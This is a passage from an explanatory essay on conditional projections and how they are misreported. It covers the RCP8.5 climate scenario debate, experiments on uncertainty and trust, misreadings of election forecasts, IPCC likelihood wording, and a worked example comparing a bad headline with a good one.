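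People who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" made a different claim from the IPCC's. If they meant that the world would follow the scenario without new climate policies, their conditional forecast of energy use now looks poor. If they let readers think that the world *was* following it, they made an unconditional forecast, which was wrong. "WRONG!" is therefore a fair description of some papers that used the scenario, but not of the IPCC's projection.

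The scenario's designers did claim that it was plausible, and critics can reasonably dispute that. If Pielke is right about coal, the designers made a mistake in 2011, regardless of what has happened to emissions since.

### Did researchers and agencies misuse it?

Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on both the RCPs and the new scenarios, told Carbon Brief that calling RCP8.5 business as usual was "incorrect". Schmidt defends the use of high scenarios and is scathing about the critics. But he also says that banks and consultants have treated climate projections as predictions, and that people planning for climate change have often assumed one particular path was the most likely.

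It is much harder to say how common misuse has been. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, quotes a count of about 20 new studies a day that used RCP8.5 in early 2020, and about 30 a day (nearly 11,000 a year) that used it or its successor in 2026. Schmidt objects that you can't tell from the number of mentions how many of the studies misused the scenario.

Schmidt gives examples of good uses of the highest scenario. In its last assessment, the IPCC described what the world would be like at 2, 3 or 4°C of warming, whenever that happened. It needed enough models that reached 4°C to calculate an average, and in practice only the highest scenario provided them. A study of rainfall at 4°C is not a prediction that the world will warm that much. Strong forcing also makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variability, much as a large dose makes a drug's effect easier to detect.

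In the comments below Schmidt's article, Pielke agrees that extreme scenarios have many legitimate scientific uses. To measure misuse, someone would have to read a sample of the studies and check whether each presents its result as a likely future. The science journalist Maarten Keulemans, whom The Blaze quotes in translation, wrote that "almost everything you read" about the future climate was wrong. He has a point about articles that presented an RCP8.5 result as the expected outcome for 2100, but the change does not affect results for lower scenarios or for a stated amount of warming.

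The Trump administrations have also accused US government agencies of misuse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in 2018 the White House dismissed a climate report from 13 federal agencies partly because it included this scenario, which the press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, called "not based on facts". The report also gave results for a much lower scenario, RCP4.5. No scenario for 2100 is a fact, so her objection would rule out the low ones too.

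An executive order of May 2025 made a better argument. It pointed out that RCP8.5 assumed people would burn more coal than they could probably recover, and that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. But it criticized agencies for using RCP8.5 to study the effects of a "higher" warming scenario. "Higher" is an accurate label, and an agency can study a high scenario without calling it likely. It would mislead people if it published only the high results or used them as its central estimate.

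### Did the revision refute climate physics?

The fall from 4.6 to 3.3°C comes entirely from the change in emissions, because Hausfather used the same climate model for every row of the table. The new High scenario has about half the carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 between 2024 and 2100, and climate physics has always implied that less carbon dioxide means less warming. If scientists had found a serious error in the physics, they would have had to change how much warming they expect from the *same* emissions.

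The climate's response to emissions is still uncertain. The top of the range for the High scenario is 4.4°C, so the world could warm by about as much as the IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5 even with much lower emissions. The scenario modellers' own explainer, IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. The claim that people have already warmed the planet depends even less on RCP8.5, because the laboratory and satellite measurements behind it involve no assumptions about future emissions.

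In a 2025 report, the US Energy Department combined the two issues, arguing that "overly sensitive models and implausible extreme scenarios" exaggerate future warming. Carbon Brief rates this claim as false in a factcheck. The complaint about scenarios has some force when someone uses the extreme one as a central estimate. The complaint about sensitivity concerns physics, and scientists can test it by comparing models with past warming. The IPCC did this in 2021 and gave less weight to models that warmed too fast. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the administration left out the Energy Department's scientific case when, in February 2026, it revoked the government's official finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

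### Are the new projections forecasts?

On 22 September 2026 The New York Times published an opinion article by the journalist David Wallace-Wells and Hausfather that called "a new round of forecasts" alarming. The next day, Pielke (2026) objected in *Fool Us Once* that there were no such forecasts, only projections that depended on scenarios, and that the numbers came from Hausfather's own article for Carbon Brief.

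He is right about the word. Van Vuuren and colleagues declined to give probabilities, and Hausfather warned in Carbon Brief against treating the Medium scenario as a forecast, since policies may change. The opinion article put the chance of passing 3°C by 2100 at about even if today's policies continue, but did not say how likely they are to continue.

Pielke also objects to the use of projections beyond 2100. The opinion article gave a 25% chance of more than 4°C by 2150 under current policies and attributed it to recent models. But energy modellers worked out emissions in the new scenarios only up to 2100. The designers then extended each path with simple rules so that scientists could study slow changes such as melting ice sheets. A probability for 2150 therefore depends on rules that weren't derived from population, technology or politics. Pielke adds that total carbon dioxide emissions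 in the High scenario by 2150 are about the same as those in RCP8.5 by 2100, and he calls the use of these extensions a "Trojan Horse" for the old scenario.

That comparison matters less than he suggests, because the extra 50 years would give people much more time to adapt. He also wrongly says that the opinion article gave 3°C a 75% likelihood this century. In the passage he quotes, that figure is for 2150. Hausfather can fairly reply that warming will continue after 2100 for as long as emissions do. He could write, "if emissions continue on this path until 2150, there is a 25% chance of more than 4°C", which would show readers that the path itself has not been assigned a probability.

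### Sound objections

A good objection to a model's result identifies an assumption and explains how the answer would change if that assumption were wrong. For example, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi identified the assumption about coal that produced the scenario's high emissions, compared it with evidence, and concluded that the scenario was very unlikely.

An implausible input discredits only the results that depend on it. If the town planner had assumed growth of 8% a year, she would have projected about 503,000 residents in 30 years. A critic could point out that hardly any town grows that fast for so long, and she should then drop that projection. The objection wouldn't weaken her projection of 90,568 residents, which assumes 2% growth.

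It is also reasonable to doubt a result if nobody has tested the model against data that the modellers had not already used. But a test can show that a model understates a danger. Schmidt describes a project that ran several ice sheet models with a low-emissions scenario and a high-emissions one, RCP8.5. Even with RCP8.5, none of the models melted Greenland's ice as fast as it has actually melted. He suggests that because the ice models respond too weakly, a scenario with too much forcing might give a more realistic answer. That is risky, because the two errors may not cancel as neatly as they did in some climate models of the 1970s.

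Relying heavily on a single assumption is a serious problem when that assumption is uncertain, but not when someone can measure the quantity well. The Oxford team had to guess how many people were at risk of severe disease. The time of a pendulum's swing also depends heavily on one quantity, the length of the string, but that is easy to measure with a ruler.

Pielke has also complained about who designs the scenarios. *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* reports that 16 of the 29 people who created the new dataset work at one of two European institutes. That is a good reason to have other groups build scenarios independently, since colleagues who have worked together for 20 years may share assumptions that none of them has thought to question. It does not show that any of the scenarios is wrong.

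### Unsound objections

All models are simplified, including the good ones, so a critic who objects to a simplification has to say what the modellers left out and what difference it makes. For example, someone could argue that 3.3°C is too high for the High scenario because climate damage would shrink the world economy enough to reduce emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues could test that by adding the damage to their models.

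Earlier work can be worthwhile even if it is later revised. Schmidt explains that scientists have to update scenarios because each new set must start from the latest observed emissions, and because governments and technology keep changing. He complains that updating them takes about a decade, which he considers far too slow. Revisions that all went in the same direction might reveal a bias, but the highest scenario gave roughly the same warming for three generations before it fell, and the 2026 revision also raised the bottom of the range.

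A model's result is not wrong just because its scenario did not occur. The lowest of the earlier climate scenarios required global emissions to fall rapidly from 2020. They did not, but that does not mean climate models are too optimistic.

A sound objection to a result does not prove the opposite. An engineer who had planned a sea wall for RCP8.5 now has good reason to reconsider its height, but she still has to choose a height. Under the Medium scenario, warming reaches 2.9°C in 2100, with a range of 2.2 to 3.9°C, and the sea will keep rising for centuries after that. If she ignores all the projections and keeps the old wall, she is still relying on a model, one that assumes the sea level won't change.

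## What do readers understand, and which wording helps?

Many people are unsure what a scientific model is, even after seeing models in the news throughout the pandemic. McCabe and Donnelly (2023), in *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, surveyed a panel of 504 people in the UK in July 2021. When asked to describe a model of how a disease spreads, 40% had no confidence in their own description. Almost a quarter of the panel said they had not been aware of such models during the pandemic, compared with only 3% of the 202 people who found the survey through Twitter. The result therefore depends a good deal on who is surveyed.

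Officials can be unsure too. *Data generation and modeling during COVID-19*, a 2026 survey of people who built or used such models, quotes a respondent who had met decision-makers willing to "only make decisions based on data, not speculation". That treats every model as speculation, although data and models are hard to separate, as the temperature record shows.

Surveys can show what people know, but not which wording would help them. To test wording, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of the same text and compare how they interpret it.

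### Headlines and the articles under them

An accurate article does not always correct a misleading headline. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested headlines that were true but drew attention to a minor point. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the past year but fallen by 10% over a decade. Readers whose headline was about the rise remembered the details less well, though they still expected burglaries to fall. In an opinion piece, an expert explained that genetically modified food was safe. Readers whose headline was about health risks drew gloomier conclusions than others who read the same text.

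Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes a second experiment, in which 47 students read invented crime reports with a photo of someone involved. The headline affected how the students felt about the person in the photo, even when the headline was about someone else. Ecker and colleagues think a headline steers how people read the article, and people then struggle to revise their first impression. The experiments were small, but they suggest that Connor's careful explanation of "eventually die out" may not have corrected the impression given by the headline above it.

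Many people see a headline without opening the article. In 2016 Maksym Gabielkov and colleagues studied links to five news outlets on Twitter and found that nobody had clicked on 59% of them. The Washington Post misreported this in a headline saying that "6 in 10 of you" would share the link without reading it. The researchers had counted links rather than people, and the unclicked links, mostly to obscure articles, made up only about 15% of shares.

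A 2024 study of Facebook by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues found that, in data on more than 35 million public posts, about 75% of shares came from people who had not clicked on the link first. Some of them may have read the article elsewhere, but much of the audience will still miss a condition that appears only in the third paragraph.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Scientists and journalists often leave out a range because they fear that readers will stop trusting them if they include one. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw a number with a range, and some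 saw a number with a statement that it was uncertain. The table gives each group's average trust on a seven-point scale, with the wording from the unemployment text.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,484,000 unemployed | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The same, with a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The same, with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

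The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by one point, while the range made little difference. Across the four online experiments, the vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the range reduced it by 0.15. The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain, but readers trusted the figure and the statisticians behind it about as much as they did without the range.

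Those figures describe the present or the past, and people might react differently to a range for the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that tested this in May 2020 with 2,309 people in the UK. Half read an estimate of current COVID-19 deaths, and half read a projection of 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Some of the second group also saw the projection's range, 371 to 1,081. Ranges had no clear effect on trust in either the estimate or the projection, but the vague sentence again lowered trust in the number. In a larger experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in a current hospitalisation rate, but only by 0.15 points out of seven.

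This is reassuring for anyone who wants to publish a range, but readers may not take much notice of the range. In the British experiment, people who saw a range thought the number no more uncertain than people who saw the number alone. Van der Bles and colleagues also tried ranges half as wide and twice as wide, and people perceived about the same uncertainty in all of them. Readers probably couldn't tell whether 142,000 was a wide range for unemployment. A reporter with a range of 600 to 12,000 deaths might therefore help readers by adding that the top figure is 20 times the bottom one, though these experiments did not test that.

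The studies disagree about whether people's existing beliefs affect how they react to stated uncertainty. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, people who disliked immigration trusted a migration figure less than others did, but both groups reacted to stated uncertainty in the same way. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 600 and 1,001 people, in which admitting uncertainty about vaccines or extreme weather lowered people's trust when the evidence agreed with their beliefs and raised it when the evidence went against them. The designs may explain the conflict, because Dries and colleagues gave people evidence pointing in opposite directions, while everyone in the migration experiment read the same figure, which did not clearly favour either side.

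### Projections that change

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models* (Dolan, 2020) reports that messages acknowledging uncertainty in COVID-19 models persuaded people less than messages presenting disaster as certain. But people who learned that scientists had reversed earlier projections trusted science less. Modellers who hide their uncertainty may therefore gain support at first but lose it when their projections change.

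Kreps and Kriner also found that people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. This conflicts with Kerr and colleagues' finding in Britain that spring. Kerr and colleagues asked about the people who had produced the number, whereas Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general, in a country where the models had become a partisan issue. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, but the two experiments cannot show which one did.

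When people read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, played down the forecasts, support for using the models fell by 13%. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, probably because people expected it.

When McCabe and Donnelly asked people in the UK how they felt about government advice that changes because of new evidence, 44% said they trusted it more and 13% said they trusted it less. People may not know how they would react in practice. The question also included a good reason for the change, unlike a headline about a "retreat".

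What people are told about a projection's limits also seems to matter. In an experiment on predictions of sea level rise, reported by Stanford News (2019), adding a best and a worst case to the most likely figure increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. The gain could disappear if the scientists added that nobody could know the full extent of the damage. Like the vague sentence in the British experiments, that statement gives readers a reason to doubt the figure without indicating how much.

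Most of these experiments measured trust minutes after people read a text. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, warn that the long-term effects may differ. Publishing a range helps mostly in the long term, because a modeller who gave a range of 371 to 1,081 deaths has less to explain if the number turns out to be 900.

### Clinton's chances in 2016

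Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at anywhere from about 70% to 99%. FiveThirtyEight's final figure was 71.4% and The New York Times's was 85%, according to iMediaEthics. The forecasters had much the same polls but disagreed, mainly about how wrong the polls could be and whether they would all be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose the election depends on three states, Clinton has an 80% chance in each, and Donald Trump has to win all three. If the polling errors in the three states are unrelated, Trump's chance is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and Clinton's is 99.2%. If the errors are always the same, Trump wins either all three states or none, and Clinton's chance is 80%. Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin have similar voters, so a pollster who misses them in one state will probably miss them in the others. Trump won each of the three by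 less than one percentage point.

A candidate's chance of winning depends as much on the size of the polling error as on the lead. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) considers a candidate with 52% of the two-party vote in the polls and a standard error of 2 points. Newspapers used to call that a statistical tie, since the margin of error is two standard errors, or 4 points. But if the errors follow a bell curve, the candidate has an 84% chance of winning the most votes. With a standard error of 1 point the chance would be 98%, and with 4 points it would be 69%. Changing only the standard error therefore produces nearly the whole range of the 2016 forecasts.

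Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) note in *Projecting Confidence* that the true error in polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report. They attribute the many forecasts above 90% to forecasters' failure to allow for this larger error.

After Trump won in 2016, many people said the forecasters had been wrong. These people had read FiveThirtyEight's 71.4% chance of a Clinton victory as a prediction that she would win, though Trump still had a chance of about 29% under that forecast, better than the chance of tossing two heads in a row. The forecast that gave Clinton a 99% chance is much harder to defend. Trump's victory was about 29 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under that one, so the result is good evidence for preferring FiveThirtyEight's, but it cannot show that 71.4% was right.

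The blog post *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that there are too few presidential elections to test such forecasts. Suppose one forecaster always gives the favourite a 75% chance and another always gives 85%. Over 20 elections, the first expects 15 favourites to win and the second expects 17. Chance could easily produce that difference, and 20 elections take about 80 years.

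### A chance of winning is not a share of the vote

Westwood and colleagues tested how 4,151 members of a survey panel interpreted such forecasts. Everyone read about an invented Senate race in which they would prefer candidate A. Some saw A's expected share of the vote, some saw A's chance of winning, and some saw both. The researchers treated a 55% vote share and an 87% chance of winning as equivalent.

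| | People who saw "55% of the vote" | People who saw "87% chance of winning" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote they expected | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Chance of winning they estimated | 59.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide. Some had confused it with the expected share of the vote. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave almost the same figure as their estimate of the vote share, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both numbers. But people who saw both estimated the chance of winning less accurately than people who saw it alone.

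The two forecasts were not strictly equivalent. Half of the people who saw only the vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points. If the true margin were that small, a candidate with 55% would be almost certain to win, not 87% likely. The researchers calculated the margin for the average of 20 simulated polls but based the 87% on how much single polls varied, so it is unclear what the right answer was for people who saw the vote share. This hardly affects the finding about landslides, since no realistic forecast would equate an 87% chance of winning with 65% of the vote.

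Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, said that the study should not have been published. He argued that people were *under*confident when they saw probabilities, and the table supports this, since people who were told 87% answered 69.9%. But the political scientist Matt Grossmann pointed out that someone can lower 75% to 65% in her head and still picture an easy win. Silver himself wrote after the 2016 election that people "associate numbers with precision", according to Washington Monthly.

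Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found much the same misreading in their experiments. In one, with 1,163 people, those who saw Clinton's chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, when her forecast share was 52.6%. Urminsky stresses that both formats mislead, since people who see only the vote share underestimate the favourite's chances. A newspaper that dropped probabilities would therefore still mislead readers.

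The evidence that forecasts keep people from voting is weaker. Westwood and colleagues tested this with a game in which 1,171 people could pay $1 to vote for their team, then won $2 if it won and lost $2 if it lost. People voted 3.4 percentage points less often when their team's chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and 6.9 points less often when it was 40 points away. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Urminsky and Shen found no clear effect on whether people said they would vote, in data from 854 people. Westwood and colleagues reply that what people say about voting is weak evidence of what they will do. In their own survey, 93% said they would vote whatever forecast they saw.

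A survey of intentions may miss a real effect, and a game with a $1 fee leaves out most of the reasons people vote. Gelman concluded that people misread the probabilities, but he did not know whether this could change the result of an election.

### "Likely" and "may"

The IPCC tries to avoid such misunderstandings by giving words fixed meanings. Its authors use these terms for the probability of an outcome:

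| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", though authors normally choose the stronger term. "High confidence" belongs to a separate scale, which describes the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

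Readers do not interpret these words as the IPCC defines them. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability the authors had in mind. Their answers were too close to 50%, so the probabilities they gave were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". People who saw the 87% election forecast also took it to be closer to 50%. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% allows a 30% chance that the outcome won't happen, while the IPCC's definition allows at most 10%.

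Giving readers the IPCC's table of definitions did not help much. Putting the numbers in the sentence worked better, as in "it is very likely (greater than 90%) that heatwaves will become more frequent". Budescu and colleagues later repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries, and the numbers again generally brought people's answers closer to the IPCC's definitions.

Headline writers rely more on "may" than on "likely". In four experiments published in 2017, Rachel Adams and other researchers tested how people interpret such words. People recognised that "might cause" is weaker than "can cause", which is weaker than "causes". But they did not consistently distinguish "might cause" from "is associated with", although the second makes no claim about causes. So readers notice that a cautious word weakens a claim, but not necessarily what kind of doubt it expresses.

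Neither "may" nor "likely" shows readers what a result depends on. A reader who knew exactly what "likely" meant could still have mistaken the IPCC's "likely" range of warming under RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, for a forecast.

### Proposals for modellers and journalists

In June 2020 Andrea Saltelli and 21 other researchers, including Roger Pielke Jr., published a manifesto for modelling in *Nature*. They asked modellers to show how much their results change when they vary all the uncertain assumptions together, and not to add detail that only makes a model look more realistic. They also asked modellers to explain whose questions and interests shaped the model, avoid numbers more precise than the evidence allows, and admit what they do not know. The first request would have helped readers of Report 9, who could see the effect of a few parameters but not of most others.

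Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation made a narrower demand that November. Full Fact reports that the regulator expects anyone in government who quotes a model's results in public to publish the key assumptions too, clearly and accessibly. At a press conference on 31 October, the prime minister had cited a reasonable worst case for the epidemic when announcing a second lockdown, but the government had not published the data and assumptions behind it. One slide from the press conference shows why this matters. It projected up to 9,000 hospital admissions a day, and the government later corrected the upper limit to 6,000, but not the central estimate, which stayed the same.

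Most advice for journalists is about what to put first. Fiona Fox mainly asks them not to "only report the big number", and the Science Media Centre advised in its 2012 guidelines that headlines should not mislead readers about the article. Vaccine researcher Mark Jit would like reporters to focus on models' results instead of modellers' opinions about policy.

Researchers have tested some of this advice on readers. Putting a number next to "likely" improves understanding, and giving a range usually reduces trust only slightly. Showing both a candidate's vote share and the chance of winning makes readers less likely to confuse the two, but it also lowers accuracy somewhat. The manifesto and the regulator's rule are harder to test because they are meant to change what modellers and governments publish. Nobody seems to have measured whether they help readers understand more.

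A more serious gap is that none of these experiments compared a projection that states its condition with the same projection without it. Omitting the condition was the most damaging change in the coverage of Report 9. Readers who see the "if" will probably understand more than readers who don't, but how much more is unknown.

### One result, two headlines

Suppose researchers model the reservoir that supplies the planner's town. They assume a summer as dry as the driest on record and no hosepipe ban, so people keep watering their gardens. In the model, the water company has to start rationing after 95 days, with a 95% range of 70 to 130 days. If the researchers add a ban to the model, the company never has to ration water. Weather records suggest a summer this dry happens about once in 50 years.

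Each of these headlines has 11 words:

- **Bad:** Scientists warn town's reservoir will run completely dry within 70 days
- **Good:** Without hosepipe ban, record drought would force rationing in 70–130 days

The first headline leaves out both conditions, the drought and the lack of a ban, and "will" turns the projection into a forecast. It also uses only the most alarming end of the range. The researchers calculated when rationing would start, not when the reservoir would be empty, and the water company would ration supplies to stop it from running dry.

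The second headline has room for both conditions and the whole range because it leaves out "scientists warn" and "completely". It still doesn't mention the model or how rare such a summer is, so the article's first sentence should include both: "A summer as dry as any on record, which happens about once in 50 years, would lead to water rationing unless the town banned hosepipes, according to a computer model."

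A reader who sees only the first headline can still ask some useful questions:

- What has to happen first? If the headline has no "if", look for one in the article or the paper.
- How likely is that condition, and who estimated it?
- What is the whole range, and which part of it is in the headline?
- What exactly did the researchers count: rationing or an empty reservoir, doomed species or extinct ones?
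- Which assumption affects the answer most, and has anyone measured it?
- Has the model done well on data that its makers had not already used?
- Does any evidence that doesn't depend on this model point the same way?
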